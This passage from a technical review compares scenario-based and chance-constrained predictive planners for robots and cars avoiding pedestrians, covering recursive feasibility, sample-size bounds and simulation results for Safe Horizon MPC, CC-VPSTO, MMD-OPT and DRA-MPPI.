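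After 100 such pedestrians, however, the chance of at least one collision is 53%. The allowed risk alone is not enough to calculate the 0.75% or the 53%, because they also depend on the robot's stopping distance and on how many pedestrians it meets.

The same allowed risk per plan can lead to very different numbers of collisions. If every plan used its full 5% and spread it evenly over the 4 seconds, the expected number of collisions in a ten-minute drive, which contains 150 such periods, would be 7.5. If every plan left all of its risk to the last second, and later plans always removed it in time, there would be no collisions.

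### When the next plan does not exist

Replanning reduces the risk only if the next problem has a solution. A controller is recursively feasible if a solution now implies a solution at every later step. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves this property for a class of linear systems with random disturbances. The usual proof takes the current plan, drops the command the vehicle has just carried out and adds a safe command at the end. The result is a valid plan for the next step, so the next problem has a solution.

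This argument fails for a planner that draws new scenarios in each cycle, because the old plan was never tested against the new ones. Suppose a plan has a risk of 0.2% and the prediction has not changed. The plan avoids all 1,237 new scenarios with probability 0.998¹²³⁷, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the planner has to find a different plan. A shift of a few centimetres is usually enough in open space, but a narrow gap between pedestrians may not leave room for it.

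Schildbach and colleagues acknowledge that scenario-based controllers do not inherently guarantee recursive feasibility, and their theory assumes that every optimization problem has a solution. They consider this reasonable for many applications, such as heating buildings, and otherwise suggest soft constraints, which a controller may violate for a large penalty. With a soft collision constraint, a vehicle's planner may return a plan that hits some of the sampled pedestrians.

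### Counting violations over a whole run

To remove the conservatism they had criticised in earlier controllers, Schildbach and colleagues limited the average number of violations over time, instead of requiring each plan to be safe with high confidence. Let $M_t$ be 1 if the system breaks its constraint at step t and 0 if it does not. For a run of L steps, the requirement is

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1L\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}M_t\right]\le\varepsilon .
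$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so it is enough to keep the mean risk of each step at or below ε. The risk of one particular draw of scenarios may be higher. By the symmetry argument for convex problems, the mean risk of the next step is at most ρ/(N + 1), which gives the sample size

$$
N\ge\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}-1 .
$$

The support rank ρ replaces the number of decision variables d and counts the independent directions in which the constraint on the next state can restrict the plan. Schildbach and colleagues prove that ρ is at most the number of commands per step (two for acceleration and steering), however long the horizon is. They also prove that, over an infinite run, the fraction of steps that violate the constraint is at most ε with probability one.

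For the car behind the truck, ρ is 1, and an allowed risk of 5% requires 19 samples instead of 90. The mean risk is then exactly 5%, and the car gives up an average of about 0.4 m of road beyond the 5% quantile, compared with 1.65 m for 90 samples. But 38% of the draws produce a plan with a risk above 5%, and 13.5% produce one with a risk above 10%. These draws are acceptable here because draws with lower risk offset them in the mean.

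The method was tested on a system with two states and two control inputs. Both states had to stay above 1 despite random disturbances, with an allowed violation rate of 10% and a planning horizon of five steps. With 19 scenarios, the system violated the constraint in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios for the same problem, and about 900 for a horizon of 20 steps, because their sample size grows with the number of decision variables.

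Schildbach and colleagues put the violation rate of the earlier methods at about 0.05% for 400 scenarios and about 0.2% for 900. The 0.05% is probably a misprint for 0.5%, because the formula gives 2/401, or 0.5%, for 400 scenarios and 2/901, or 0.2%, for 900, and they describe the longer horizon as the worse case. With either figure, the earlier methods' violation rate was at most a twentieth of the allowed rate.

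Scenario removal brought back a little conservatism. When the controller used 1,295 scenarios and discarded 100 of them, the violation rate was 8.06%. Removal mainly made the controller steadier, as the standard deviation of the cost fell from 0.54 to 0.42 while the average fell only from 3.78 to 3.72.

### When a violation is a crash

Schildbach and colleagues had buildings and wind turbines in mind. A room can be slightly too cold for an hour without much harm, and a turbine blade can withstand occasional high stress. But if a violation is a collision, a 10% violation rate is far too high, since a vehicle that replans 20 times a second would violate the constraint twice a second on average.

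The time average becomes meaningful for vehicles when ε is much smaller. The probability of at least one collision on a trip is at most the expected number of violations, a relation that *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* also uses to limit the risk over a tree of possible futures. To keep the collision risk of a ten-minute drive with 12,000 plans below 1%, ε must therefore be about one in 1.2 million, which requires about 2.4 million scenarios per plan with two commands. This is an upper bound, because nobody is close enough to hit for most of a drive and the formula does not account for that.

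The assumption that every planning problem has a solution causes more trouble than the sample size. A car that drives at 15 m/s and replans every 50 milliseconds covers 75 cm before the next plan, and full braking at 8 m/s² shortens this by only 1 cm. Whether the car hits something in that time therefore depends almost entirely on earlier commands. If they brought the car too close to an obstacle, the next problem has no solution, and the theorem no longer applies.

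The theorem also requires disturbances to be independent across steps. A pedestrian who has started to cross usually continues, so successive prediction errors are not independent. The time average is therefore better suited to requirements such as a comfortable following distance than to collision avoidance, unless something else ensures that the vehicle can always stop.

### Lane changes on the highway

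Highway planners have used small numbers of scenarios in this way. *Scenario model predictive control for lane change assistance on highways* (2015) uses them to decide whether a lane change is safe and to compute its trajectory. Cesari, Schildbach and colleagues (2017) extend the approach to automated driving in *Scenario Model Predictive Control for Lane Change Assistance and Autonomous Driving* and point out that scenarios can come from any model or from recorded data. The time-average formula requires 39 scenarios for a car with two commands and an allowed violation rate of 5%, whereas Safe Horizon MPC needs more than a thousand to limit the risk of a whole plan.

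A few scenarios can represent the likely behaviour of the surrounding traffic, but they will usually miss a rare emergency stop. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Zhang, 2026) adds such an event as a worst-case scenario, which the planner has to avoid along with a limited number of normal scenarios. The prediction method runs several motion models side by side for each vehicle, one for each intention. It gives more weight to the models that fit the observed motion and takes into account how the vehicles affect one another. *Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Zeinali and Schildbach, 2023) uses the same prediction method.

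These normal scenarios represent typical manoeuvres and are not independent random samples, so the scenario theorems provide no risk limit for them. The protection comes from planning for the worst case. Zhang found the resulting control strategy conservative, as is common in robust planning, and developed a second controller that reduces this by using contingency planning. The vehicle prepares a normal plan and an emergency plan that begin with the same command, so it can drive for the likely future as long as its next move leaves the emergency plan available. Zhang tested the controllers in the driving simulator IPG CarMaker.

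*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues) combines a chance-constrained planner with a fail-safe trajectory. *Combining stochastic and scenario model predictive control* uses scenarios to represent the possible manoeuvres of other vehicles, such as a lane change, and chance constraints to cover deviations from each manoeuvre. This reduces the number of scenarios but does not by itself ensure that the next planning problem has a solution.

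### Crossing pedestrians with a limit on each step

Simulations by De Groot and colleagues give a first impression of how a scenario planner with a large sample behaves in closed loop. They tested S-MPCC, the planner that limits the risk of each time step separately, on a robot that follows the centre line of a road while two, four or six pedestrians cross it. The predicted positions had a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. They compared S-MPCC with two other planners, with 100 runs for each method. MPCC keeps out of an ellipse around each pedestrian's predicted position, and CADRL follows a policy that a neural network learned by trial and error.

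Collision risk was measured at the first step of each plan, the only step the robot starts before it replans. The allowed risk was 1.11%.

| Pedestrians | Highest first-step risk, CADRL | Highest first-step risk, MPCC | Highest first-step risk, S-MPCC | Mean time to goal, CADRL / MPCC / S-MPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 13% | 0.007% | 7.67 / 7.61 / 7.14 s |
| 4 | 83% | 14% | 0.006% | 7.94 / 8.13 / 7.54 s |
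| 6 | 86% | 12% | 0.034% | 8.68 / 8.27 / 7.40 s |

S-MPCC had no collisions, and its highest risk was about 3% of the allowed limit. It still reached the goal sooner than the other two planners.

De Groot and colleagues attribute S-MPCC's time savings to its smoother driving. MPCC often switched sides when passing a pedestrian, and it collided when it had no plan left. S-MPCC tends to stay with its first choice because its half-planes follow the previous plan. Its caution also had little downside here because the predictions were narrow, with three standard deviations equal to only 30 cm.

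The drawback of S-MPCC was its computing time. With six pedestrians, it took 18 milliseconds per plan on average but up to 66 milliseconds, more than the 50 available. Considering only pedestrians near the planned path reduced the maximum to 41 milliseconds.

They then truncated the Gaussian predictions to test other distributions, with a pedestrian radius of 30 cm instead of zero. With predictions truncated at 3.5 standard deviations in every direction, the highest first-step risk was 0.3%. With the width truncated at 2.5 standard deviations, to represent people who stay on a crosswalk, it reached 2.04%, nearly twice the limit. All of the excess came from one run, in which the 3-second horizon was too short to cover the whole crossing and the robot drove into a position from which no plan could satisfy the constraints. In the other runs, the risk stayed at or below 0.7%.

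This run shows why recursive feasibility matters in practice. Each earlier plan met its own limit, but together they led the robot into a situation with no feasible plan. De Groot and colleagues suggest a longer horizon, which would reveal the problem earlier but require more computation.

### Eight pedestrians with a limit on the whole plan

Safe Horizon MPC limits the joint risk of the whole 4-second plan to 5%. In 2023, De Groot and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian planner that limits the risk for each step and each pedestrian separately. All planners used the same cost function and solver and were given the exact distribution of the pedestrians' motion. Each planner was tested in 100 runs.

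With four pedestrians, Safe Horizon MPC was no faster than a Gaussian planner with a risk limit of 0.25% per step and pedestrian. It needed 5.64 seconds on average, and the Gaussian planner needed 5.33 seconds. De Groot and colleagues attribute the similar performance to replanning. Separate limits for each step overstate the risk much more for the distant part of a plan than for the next few steps. As the robot approaches a pedestrian, the near steps become the ones that matter, and most of the excess caution disappears.

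With eight pedestrians, the Gaussian planner was limited to a risk of 0.03125% per step and pedestrian, which guarantees the same 5% for the whole plan. It took 18.25 seconds, and its riskiest plan had a collision risk of 0.16%. Safe Horizon MPC, which uses a joint limit, took 15.63 seconds, 14% less, and its riskiest plan reached 1.28%. The difference in time is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

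De Groot and colleagues revised the planner for the 2025 journal version. It now uses a single, heavily penalized slack variable that relaxes all collision constraints by the same distance, instead of removing scenarios. The robot slows down when the slack is not zero. They raised the limit on the number of support scenarios from nine to ten and the sample size from 1,237 to 1,351. They also added a deterministic planner that treats the mean prediction as certain. The results with eight pedestrians were as follows.

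| Planner | Allowed risk | Highest risk of a plan | Mean duration | Collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | None stated | 99.9% | 10.1 s | 102 |
| Gaussian | 5% per step and pedestrian | 22.6% | 10.3 s | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.25% per step and pedestrian | 1.59% | 16.9 s | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.03125% per step and pedestrian | 0.19% | 18.4 s | 0 |
| S-MPCC | 0.25% per step | 0.02% | 19.2 s | 0 |
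| Safe Horizon MPC | 5% for the whole plan | 0.92% | 16.0 s | 0 |

The two planners with the same 5% guarantee compared much as before, at 16.0 and 18.4 seconds. S-MPCC was the slowest because its large sample makes it very cautious. Its computation was also too slow, averaging 83 milliseconds per plan.

The Gaussian planner in the second row drove through the crowd in 10.3 seconds without hitting anyone, even though its plans had a risk of up to 22.6%. This weakens the case for the planners below it. Open-loop risk greatly overstated the danger because the pedestrians kept a roughly constant velocity and the robot could correct its course in time. However, the test is too small to show that this planner is safe, since the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% per run after 100 runs without a collision. The robot also came much closer to people than it did with Safe Horizon MPC,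 with an average minimum distance of 12 cm compared with 34 cm.

De Groot and colleagues also ran Safe Horizon MPC on a simulated car in CARLA. The planner represented the car with three discs, and the pedestrians could start to cross at any moment. In one case the car kept its distance so that the pedestrians could cross, and in another it passed behind them. These were two demonstrations, without collision statistics. At 10 plans a second, 100 milliseconds were available for each plan. Planning took 88 milliseconds on average, but up to 135 milliseconds in the worst case.

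### Pedestrians who change direction

The ranking of the planners changed when pedestrians could turn suddenly. De Groot and colleagues gave each pedestrian a 2.5% chance of switching from walking straight to walking diagonally in every 0.2-second step. The prediction model included this rule, so it produced 21 possible modes for each pedestrian, one for each possible turning time and one for not turning. The 2023 tests with eight pedestrians gave these results.

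| Planner | Highest risk of a plan | Mean duration | Collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% per step and pedestrian | 33.5% | 17.0 s | 8 |
| Gaussian, 0.25% per step and pedestrian | 2.15% | 18.0 s | 6 |
| Gaussian, 0.03125% per step and pedestrian | 0.28% | 18.6 s | 0 |
| Safe Horizon MPC, 5% for the whole plan | 1.26% | 18.0 s | 3 |

Safe Horizon MPC collided three times, while the Gaussian planner with the same guarantee did not collide. De Groot and colleagues report that the collisions happened when a pedestrian began to cross towards the robot. The prediction changed abruptly between two planning cycles, the optimisation had no solution, and the robot froze. The simulated pedestrians do not make way, so they can walk into a stationary robot.

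None of this contradicts the 5% guarantee. A plan could have a total risk of 1.26%, all of it in futures where one particular pedestrian turns during the next step. If that turn has a probability of 2.5% and it happens, the plan's risk jumps to 1.26/2.5, or about 50%. The plan was within its limit when the planner computed it, but the robot now has to replace it at once.

A replacement plan may not exist because the scenarios change once the pedestrian turns. Before the turn, only about 31 of the 1,237 sampled futures have that pedestrian turning in the next step, so the old plan had to avoid only those 31 turning paths. After the turn, all 1,237 new scenarios have the pedestrian on the diagonal path, including many extreme variations missing from the old sample. A robot that was just outside the 31 paths may already be inside the region that the new scenarios rule out.

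A smaller allowed risk helps because it keeps the robot farther from the pedestrian before the turn. Collisions do become rarer in the results as the highest plan risk falls, but far from proportionally. Reducing that risk from 33.5% to 2.15% lowered the number of collisions only from eight to six. Collisions depend on how much room the robot has when the prediction changes, which the plan's risk measures only indirectly.

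The difference between three collisions and none could also be chance. If both planners had the same collision rate and the three collisions occurred in separate runs, all three would happen with Safe Horizon MPC about one time in eight. The Gaussian planner also had an unrealistic amount of time to plan. It took 148 milliseconds per plan because it had to handle all 21 modes, while a robot that replans 20 times a second has only 50. Safe Horizon MPC took 29 milliseconds on average. The difference in duration, 18.0 against 18.6 seconds, is smaller than its standard error.

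In the 2025 version of this test, Safe Horizon MPC took 16.3 seconds, against 18.8 for the Gaussian planner with the same guarantee, and its highest plan risk was 1.07%. The deterministic planner collided 25 times. De Groot and colleagues replaced the collision column with the minimum distance and gave no collision count for the other planners, so there is no updated figure for the three collisions reported in 2023. The optimisation was still infeasible without slack 50 times, and the number of support scenarios exceeded its limit six times. These cases make up fewer than two per thousand of the roughly 33,000 plans, but a single one at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a collision.

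### Where the unused risk comes from

Safe Horizon MPC was much less cautious than the planners with the same guarantee. In the 2023 results with eight pedestrians walking straight, its riskiest plan had eight times the risk of the Gaussian planner's riskiest plan. Its highest risk in each of the three tests was still only 1.13% to 1.28%, about a quarter of the allowed 5%. In the revised version, it was about a fifth.

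These are the highest values, and most plans had a much lower risk. Because the guarantee has a confidence of 99%, about 336 of the 33,564 plans in the revised eight-pedestrian test could have had a risk above 5% without violating it. The highest risk was 0.92%.

The number of support scenarios explains most of this. The symmetry argument behind the mean risk needs convexity only to limit that number. With at most ten support scenarios among 1,351, the mean risk is therefore at most 10/1,352, or 0.74%, and no tuning of the cost function could have brought it near 5%. The estimated number of support scenarios reached ten in only two plans, so the mean was lower still.

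With fewer scenarios, the plans would use more of the allowed risk. If every plan had ten support scenarios, 199 scenarios would be enough to keep the mean risk at 5%, which is the time-average criterion of Schildbach and colleagues applied to whole plans. But a little under half of the plans could then exceed 5%. The newer wait-and-judge theorem permits a smaller cut in the number of scenarios, which would preserve the high confidence that a plan's risk stays within 5%.

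It is uncertain how much time the robot would gain by using its full 5% risk allowance. In the revised test, one Gaussian planner took 16.9 seconds with a highest plan risk of 1.59%, and another took 10.3 seconds with 22.6%. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic risk scale gives about 14 seconds at 5%, compared with 16.0 for Safe Horizon MPC. The 2023 results give nearly the same estimate. This saving of about two seconds is for pedestrians who keep walking straight. When they could turn, even the Gaussian planner with a highest plan risk of 2.15% collided six times in 100 runs, so a robot that used its full allowance would probably have collided more often than Safe Horizon MPC did.

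## Comparisons with planners that tolerate some sampled collisions

Safe Horizon MPC used at most about a quarter of its allowed risk, because a plan that avoids collisions in more than a thousand sampled futures usually avoids them in nearly all other futures. Some other planners accept collisions in a few of the sampled futures. The simplest method, sample average approximation, draws N futures and accepts a candidate plan if it collides in at most εN of them, where ε is the risk limit. With 100 futures and a limit of 5%, the plan may collide in up to five.

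The number of sampled collisions gives only an estimate of a plan's true risk. If the limit is five collisions in 100 sampled futures, a plan with a true risk of 8% passes 18% of the time. Optimisation makes such errors more likely, because the optimiser searches for plans with low objective values that pass the test, and some of them pass by luck.

### A margin on the count

Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, correct for this by permitting fewer collisions than εN. Their planner computes the permitted number k from the binomial distribution:

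$$
k=\max\Bigl\{\,j:\ \sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta\Bigr\}.
$$

A plan whose true risk is ε or more then has a probability of at most β of passing. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the planner permits one collision in 100 samples, where simple counting permits five, and 38 in 1,000, where simple counting permits 50. With fewer than 59 samples, even a plan with no sampled collisions fails.

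The same sum appeared for the car behind the truck, which drew extra scenarios and discarded the rearmost ones. With β = 0.01, the car could discard ten of 398 scenarios, and the formula of Brudermüller and colleagues gives the same result.

CC-VPSTO represents a plan as a few points that the robot must pass through. An evolutionary search tries many sets of points, simulates each plan against all N sampled futures and adds a heavy penalty for every collision beyond k. Because the search needs no gradients, CC-VPSTO can handle obstacles of any shape and any prediction model that can generate samples.

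In the main open-loop test, a disc-shaped robot passes a single stationary obstacle whose position is uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution. Brudermüller and colleagues computed 100,000 plans for each setting and checked each on 10,000 new obstacle positions. The results for a 5% limit follow.

| Samples N | Permitted collisions k | Mean risk | Plans with a risk above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
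| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 5.4% |

The mean risk is 44% of the allowance with 100 samples and 79% with 1,000. All the scenario planners in the earlier tests used much less of it. Close to 5% of plans exceed the limit, as intended.

This obstacle is almost the same case as the truck. If the risk depended on a single number, such as how far the robot swings out, the mean risk would be (k + 1)/(N + 1), or 2.0% and 3.9%. The measured means are close to these values, so the test provides little evidence about plans with many independent choices. Even here, more than 5% of plans exceeded the risk limit in 17 of the 20 combinations of risk level and sample size, with a maximum of 7.5%.

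With 200 samples of an obstacle position drawn from three separate Gaussian clusters, the robot needed 4.7 seconds on average at a 5% risk limit and 2.8 seconds at 20%. At the 20% limit, 6.9% of the plans were riskier than allowed.

Brudermüller and colleagues also let the robot replan four times a second among four or five moving obstacles, with 100 samples per plan and 1,000 runs in each of three environments. With a 5% limit on each plan's collision probability, there were no collisions. With an 80% limit, half the runs in the hardest environment ended in a collision, about as many as for a planner that avoided only the average predicted trajectory. They considered a 40% limit a good compromise between speed and safety, so the limit for a single plan is a poor guide to how often a robot that keeps replanning will collide.

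Another closed-loop test compared the planner with the margin to one that simply counts sampled collisions and one that limits conditional value-at-risk, at an allowed risk of 20%. With few samples, only the planner with the margin combined a high success rate with few collisions. With many samples, simple counting did about as well, because the margin shrinks towards zero.

### What the margin does not cover

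The formula holds for a plan chosen independently of the samples. CC-VPSTO uses the samples to choose its plan, so Brudermüller and colleagues call the method heuristic in general. A plan with a 6% collision risk passes the test with 100 samples about 1.5% of the time. If a search examined a thousand such plans and they collided in unrelated futures, about 15 would pass. Neighbouring plans mostly hit the same sampled obstacles, which reduces this selection effect but does not eliminate it.

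Campi and Garatti's theorem on discarding scenarios accounts for the plan being chosen using the same samples that test it. For a convex problem with four decision variables, again with 1,000 samples and ε = β = 0.05, the theorem allows 21 sampled collisions, while CC-VPSTO allows 38. With 100 samples, the theorem cannot certify a risk of 5% for such a problem even if the plan avoids every sampled collision.

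Brudermüller and colleagues derived a bound that covers every possible plan at once, which makes it extremely conservative. For a disc-shaped robot and one disc-shaped obstacle at one time step, it needs about 33,000 samples before it can certify any plan at a 5% limit. Scenario theory needs far fewer because it only has to cover the plan the optimiser returns, which depends on a few support scenarios.

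CC-VPSTO can also regain its guarantee by drawing N new samples and applying the same test to the finished plan. Because the new samples are independent of the plan, the formula holds exactly, regardless of the optimiser or the number of support scenarios. But the test often rejects acceptable plans. With 1,000 new samples, a plan with a true risk of 3% passes about 94% of the time, while one with a risk of 4% passes only about 41% of the time. If a plan fails, the robot must find and test another, and each extra test gives a bad plan another chance to pass. With ten attempts and β = 0.05, the chance that a bad plan passes at least once could reach 40%. Brudermüller and colleagues therefore suggest capping the number of attempts and keeping a fallback manoeuvre ready.

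They offer a second argument for a robot that replans often. If successive plans barely differ, a sampled obstacle that hits one plan probably hits all the plans under consideration, so the samples behave as if the plan had been fixed before they were drawn. Their proof assumes that this holds for all but a small share of futures, and they add that share to the risk limit. The assumption is doubtful when the robot must choose between passing in front of a pedestrian and passing behind, and they acknowledge that a planner cannot easily check it.

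The CC-VPSTO paper compares its method with scenario optimisation mostly in words, objecting that scenario optimisation requires large samples and that its theory mostly covers convex or quasi-convex problems. The general theorem of 2018 extends the theory to non-convex problems. The paper's closest experimental comparison is with a version of CC-VPSTO that allows no collisions in its 100 samples, which is in effect a scenario planner with 100 scenarios.

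### Replacing many samples with a few

MMD-OPT, Sharma and Singh's planner, reduces the number of samples instead of counting collisions. It draws 100 trajectories for each obstacle, keeps a small weighted subset and checks the plan only against that subset, so it does not detect collisions with the other trajectories.

For each sampled trajectory i, the planner calculates an overlap $c_i$ at the worst time step. It is 0 if the vehicles do not touch and rises to 1 if their centres coincide. A perfectly safe plan would have an overlap of zero in every future. The planner measures how far the actual overlaps are from this ideal using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions:

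$$
R=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_iw_jK(c_i,c_j)-2\sum_i w_iK(c_i,0)+1,\qquad K(a,b)=e^{-|a-b|/\sigma}.
$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and the kernel K is close to 1 for similar overlaps. With five equally weighted samples and σ = 1, if one sample has an overlap of 0.5, then R = (1/5)²(2 − 2e^(−0.5)) = 0.031. If two samples do, R is four times as large. If only one does and the overlap is 0.1, R falls to 0.008. R therefore accounts for severity, which a chance constraint ignores, but it is not a probability. The planner adds R to the driving cost and has no risk limit ε that could leave it without a plan.

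The planner picks the subset by searching for the samples, weights and kernel width that best reproduce the full pool of 100 by the same distance measure. Sharma and Singh tested this on a vehicle that was more likely to change lane in one direction than in the other. The selected trajectories split between the two manoeuvres roughly in proportion to their true probabilities, which the algorithm was not given.

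The estimate of R also provably converges as the sample grows. For 100 samples and 99% confidence, however, the theorem allows an error of up to 1.26, which is too loose to limit the risk of an actual plan because R itself cannot exceed 2 when the weights are positive.

The tests define a plan's collision rate as the share of newly sampled trajectories that hit it. When an obstacle could either keep its lane or change it, and each planner used five samples, MMD-OPT's median collision rate was a third of the rate for planners that minimised either the average number of collisions or the conditional value-at-risk. On 160 nuScenes scenes with Trajectron++ predictions, the median was zero for all three planners, both when the car stayed in its lane and when it could change lanes. MMD-OPT had the lowest worst-case rate in both settings, and with 25 samples its worst-case rate in the lane-change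 setting was about half that of the others.

### How many samples the scenario planner had

The scenario planner that collided significantly more often than MMD-OPT used only as many samples as MMD-OPT's subset contained. Sharma and Singh do not state the subset size for this test, but their preceding experiment uses 5 samples and their timing experiments use 5 to 50.

With so few samples, the guarantees are weak even in the favourable case of the car behind the truck, where only one scenario can support the plan.

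| Samples N | Mean risk | Risk limit with 99% confidence | Chance that the risk exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 37% | 60% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 17% | 28% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

With five samples and two support scenarios, the mean risk would be a third. The general theorem for non-convex problems gives an even weaker guarantee, limiting the risk to 86% with five samples and one support scenario. A scenario planner with five samples is therefore likely to collide often. The comparison shows that five well-chosen trajectories work better than five random ones, but it doesn't test the scenario approach with the sample size that its guarantee requires.

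MMD-OPT also had more information, because it drew its subset from a pool of 100 trajectories. The scenario planner could have avoided all 100 without another call to the prediction model. With at most two support scenarios, its mean risk would then have been at most 2%, though its plan might have been slower or more roundabout.

Two further details weaken the comparison. Sharma and Singh solved the scenario program with CasADi, a general optimisation toolbox, but used their own sampling-based optimiser for MMD-OPT, so the solvers may account for part of the difference. The plot's caption also calls the baseline "noise-ignorant" and deterministic, which would fit a planner that avoids a single predicted trajectory better than one that avoids several samples.

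In the comparisons with the other risk measures, Sharma and Singh made sure every plan reached a risk cost of zero. For MMD-OPT, this essentially means the plan avoided every trajectory in its subset. If they did the same in the scenario test, both planners avoided every trajectory they were given, and their results differed because of the choice of trajectories and the solver.

### Should every sample count equally?

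In *Hilbert Space Embedding-based Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Uncertain Obstacle Trajectory Prediction*, Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already criticised the scenario approach for giving every sampled trajectory equal importance, however unlikely. Their planner, the predecessor of MMD-OPT, uses the same risk measure but selects samples differently.

Scenario-based planning accounts for probability only in part. A likely manoeuvre appears in more samples than an unlikely one, but a single sample excludes a piece of road just as completely as 95 samples would. An unlikely manoeuvre that is sampled once can therefore block the only gap, unless the planner uses scenario removal.

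In the main example, a neighbouring vehicle has a 5% chance of merging into the ego vehicle's lane and a 95% chance of moving to the lane beside it. The planners draw 100 trajectories and keep ten. The baseline follows the selection rule of S-MPCC, the 2021 planner of de Groot and colleagues, and keeps the samples closest to colliding with an initial plan, which are the unlikely merges. The optimiser then avoids these merges by steering into the path that the neighbouring vehicle will probably take.

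Over 100 similar scenes, an average of 9.4% of 1,000 new trajectories collided with the baseline's plan, compared with 2.8% for the plan of Sharma and colleagues. In about a quarter of 1,300 nuScenes scenes, almost every new trajectory hit the baseline's plan. This happened to the plan of Sharma and colleagues in only one scene.

This test also uses very few samples. A plan that avoids ten random samples and has one support scenario has a mean risk of 9.1%, close to the baseline's result. A plan that avoids all 100 samples and has at most two support scenarios has a mean risk of at most 2%, below the competing method's 2.8%.

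S-MPCC's polygon keeps the robot near its previous plan, so obstacles far from that plan rarely matter. In their test, Sharma and colleagues kept S-MPCC's selection rule but dropped the polygon and let their own optimiser move the vehicle freely, so the trajectories the rule ignored became dangerous. Their example shows that the rule can fail, but in a planner that de Groot and colleagues did not propose.

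Prediction time is a stronger argument for small samples than either comparison, but measured times give a planner little reason to use five samples when it could use 100. Sharma and colleagues found that Trajectron++, predicting the motion of five vehicles on a laptop GPU, took 75 milliseconds to generate 16 samples, 80 for 128 and 202 for 1,024. Extrapolating from the last two figures suggests about 230 milliseconds for the 1,237 scenarios of Safe Horizon MPC, which has 50 milliseconds for a whole planning cycle. Even 16 samples take longer than that, and generating 128 takes only slightly longer than generating 16.

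### A test against Safe Horizon MPC

*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) compares its planner with a complete scenario planner. The comparison carries some weight because Javier Alonso-Mora co-wrote both this paper and the one on Safe Horizon MPC, so his group had good reason to run the scenario planner properly.

DRA-MPPI builds on model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. In each cycle, the planner does the following.

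1. It generates 400 random variations of its previous commands and simulates the trajectory each one produces.
2. At each of 20 time steps, it scatters 20,000 points over the area that the trajectories cover and evaluates the predicted density of pedestrians at each point.
3. It estimates the collision risk of every trajectory at every step from the points near the robot. All 400 trajectories share the same points, which keeps the 8,000 estimates affordable.
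4. It gives a very high cost to trajectories whose risk exceeds 5% at a step and adds a smaller cost for any risk below that.
5. It averages the 400 command sequences, giving much more weight to the cheaper ones, and applies the first command.

Because the random points are positions in space rather than futures, the planner needs a formula for the predicted density, such as a mixture of Gaussians, and cannot work with a network that returns only trajectories. Its 5% limit covers all pedestrians together but applies to each time step separately, which is much looser over a 20-step plan than the limit of Safe Horizon MPC. Averaging can also break the limit. If half the good trajectories pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, their average may run straight into the pedestrian. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on replanning to settle on one side.

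In simulation, a robot drove along a 6-metre-wide corridor while pedestrians crossed it. The pedestrians avoided the robot and one another, but the planners predicted that they would keep a constant velocity. In a fourth setting, pedestrians could turn diagonally, and the planners received multimodal predictions. Each row of the next table gives the results of 100 runs, and each pair of values lists Safe Horizon MPC first and DRA-MPPI second. The risk counts only the current time step, and the table gives its highest value during a run, averaged over the runs.

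| Setting | Success rate | Time to finish | Highest risk | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pedestrians | 99% / 100% | 19.6 / 19.1 s | 4.7% / 2.0% | 54 / 97 ms |
| 8 pedestrians | 96% / 98% | 20.3 / 19.7 s | 5.1% / 3.4% | 59 / 110 ms |
| 12 pedestrians | 96% / 98% | 21.3 / 19.9 s | 5.1% / 4.0% | 61 / 114 ms |
| 8 pedestrians who may turn | 95% / 99% | 20.9 / 19.7 s | 5.3% / 2.4% | 75 / 119 ms |

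An MPPI planner that avoided only the mean predictions succeeded in 86% of runs with four pedestrians and 43% with twelve, so accounting for uncertainty helps both planners a great deal. Over all 400 runs, Safe Horizon MPC failed 14 times and DRA-MPPI five times. If the two were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in sixteen, so the evidence that DRA-MPPI fails less often is moderate. The evidence on speed is clearer because the 1.5-second difference with twelve pedestrians is about nine times its standard error.

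Trevisan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the planners behave near the risk limit. Safe Horizon MPC follows its reference path closely and often ends up near pedestrians. If it then finds no feasible plan, it relaxes its constraints and brakes, which delays it and raises the risk. DRA-MPPI keeps its distance earlier because its cost function penalizes risk even below the limit. This penalty has little to do with tolerating sampled collisions, and a scenario planner's cost function could include a similar term. The tests do not separate the penalty's effect from that of the different constraint.

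Safe Horizon MPC took about half to two thirds as long as DRA-MPPI to compute its plans, but it runs in C++ and DRA-MPPI runs in PyTorch. Both finished within the simulation's 200-millisecond cycle.

A planner can also avoid sampling if it can list the possible futures. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* replaces the chance constraint with a smooth approximation that adds little conservatism, and the planner's collision rate stays below the allowed 5%.

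### Checking whether the predicted risk is right

A planner that uses most of its allowance depends on accurate risk estimates. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* tests these estimates by comparing the predicted risk with how often the robot collides. It uses proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true probability. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. If a planner predicts a 5% risk in each of 100 situations and 20 of them end in a collision, its score is 0.183. A prediction of 20% would have scored 0.160.

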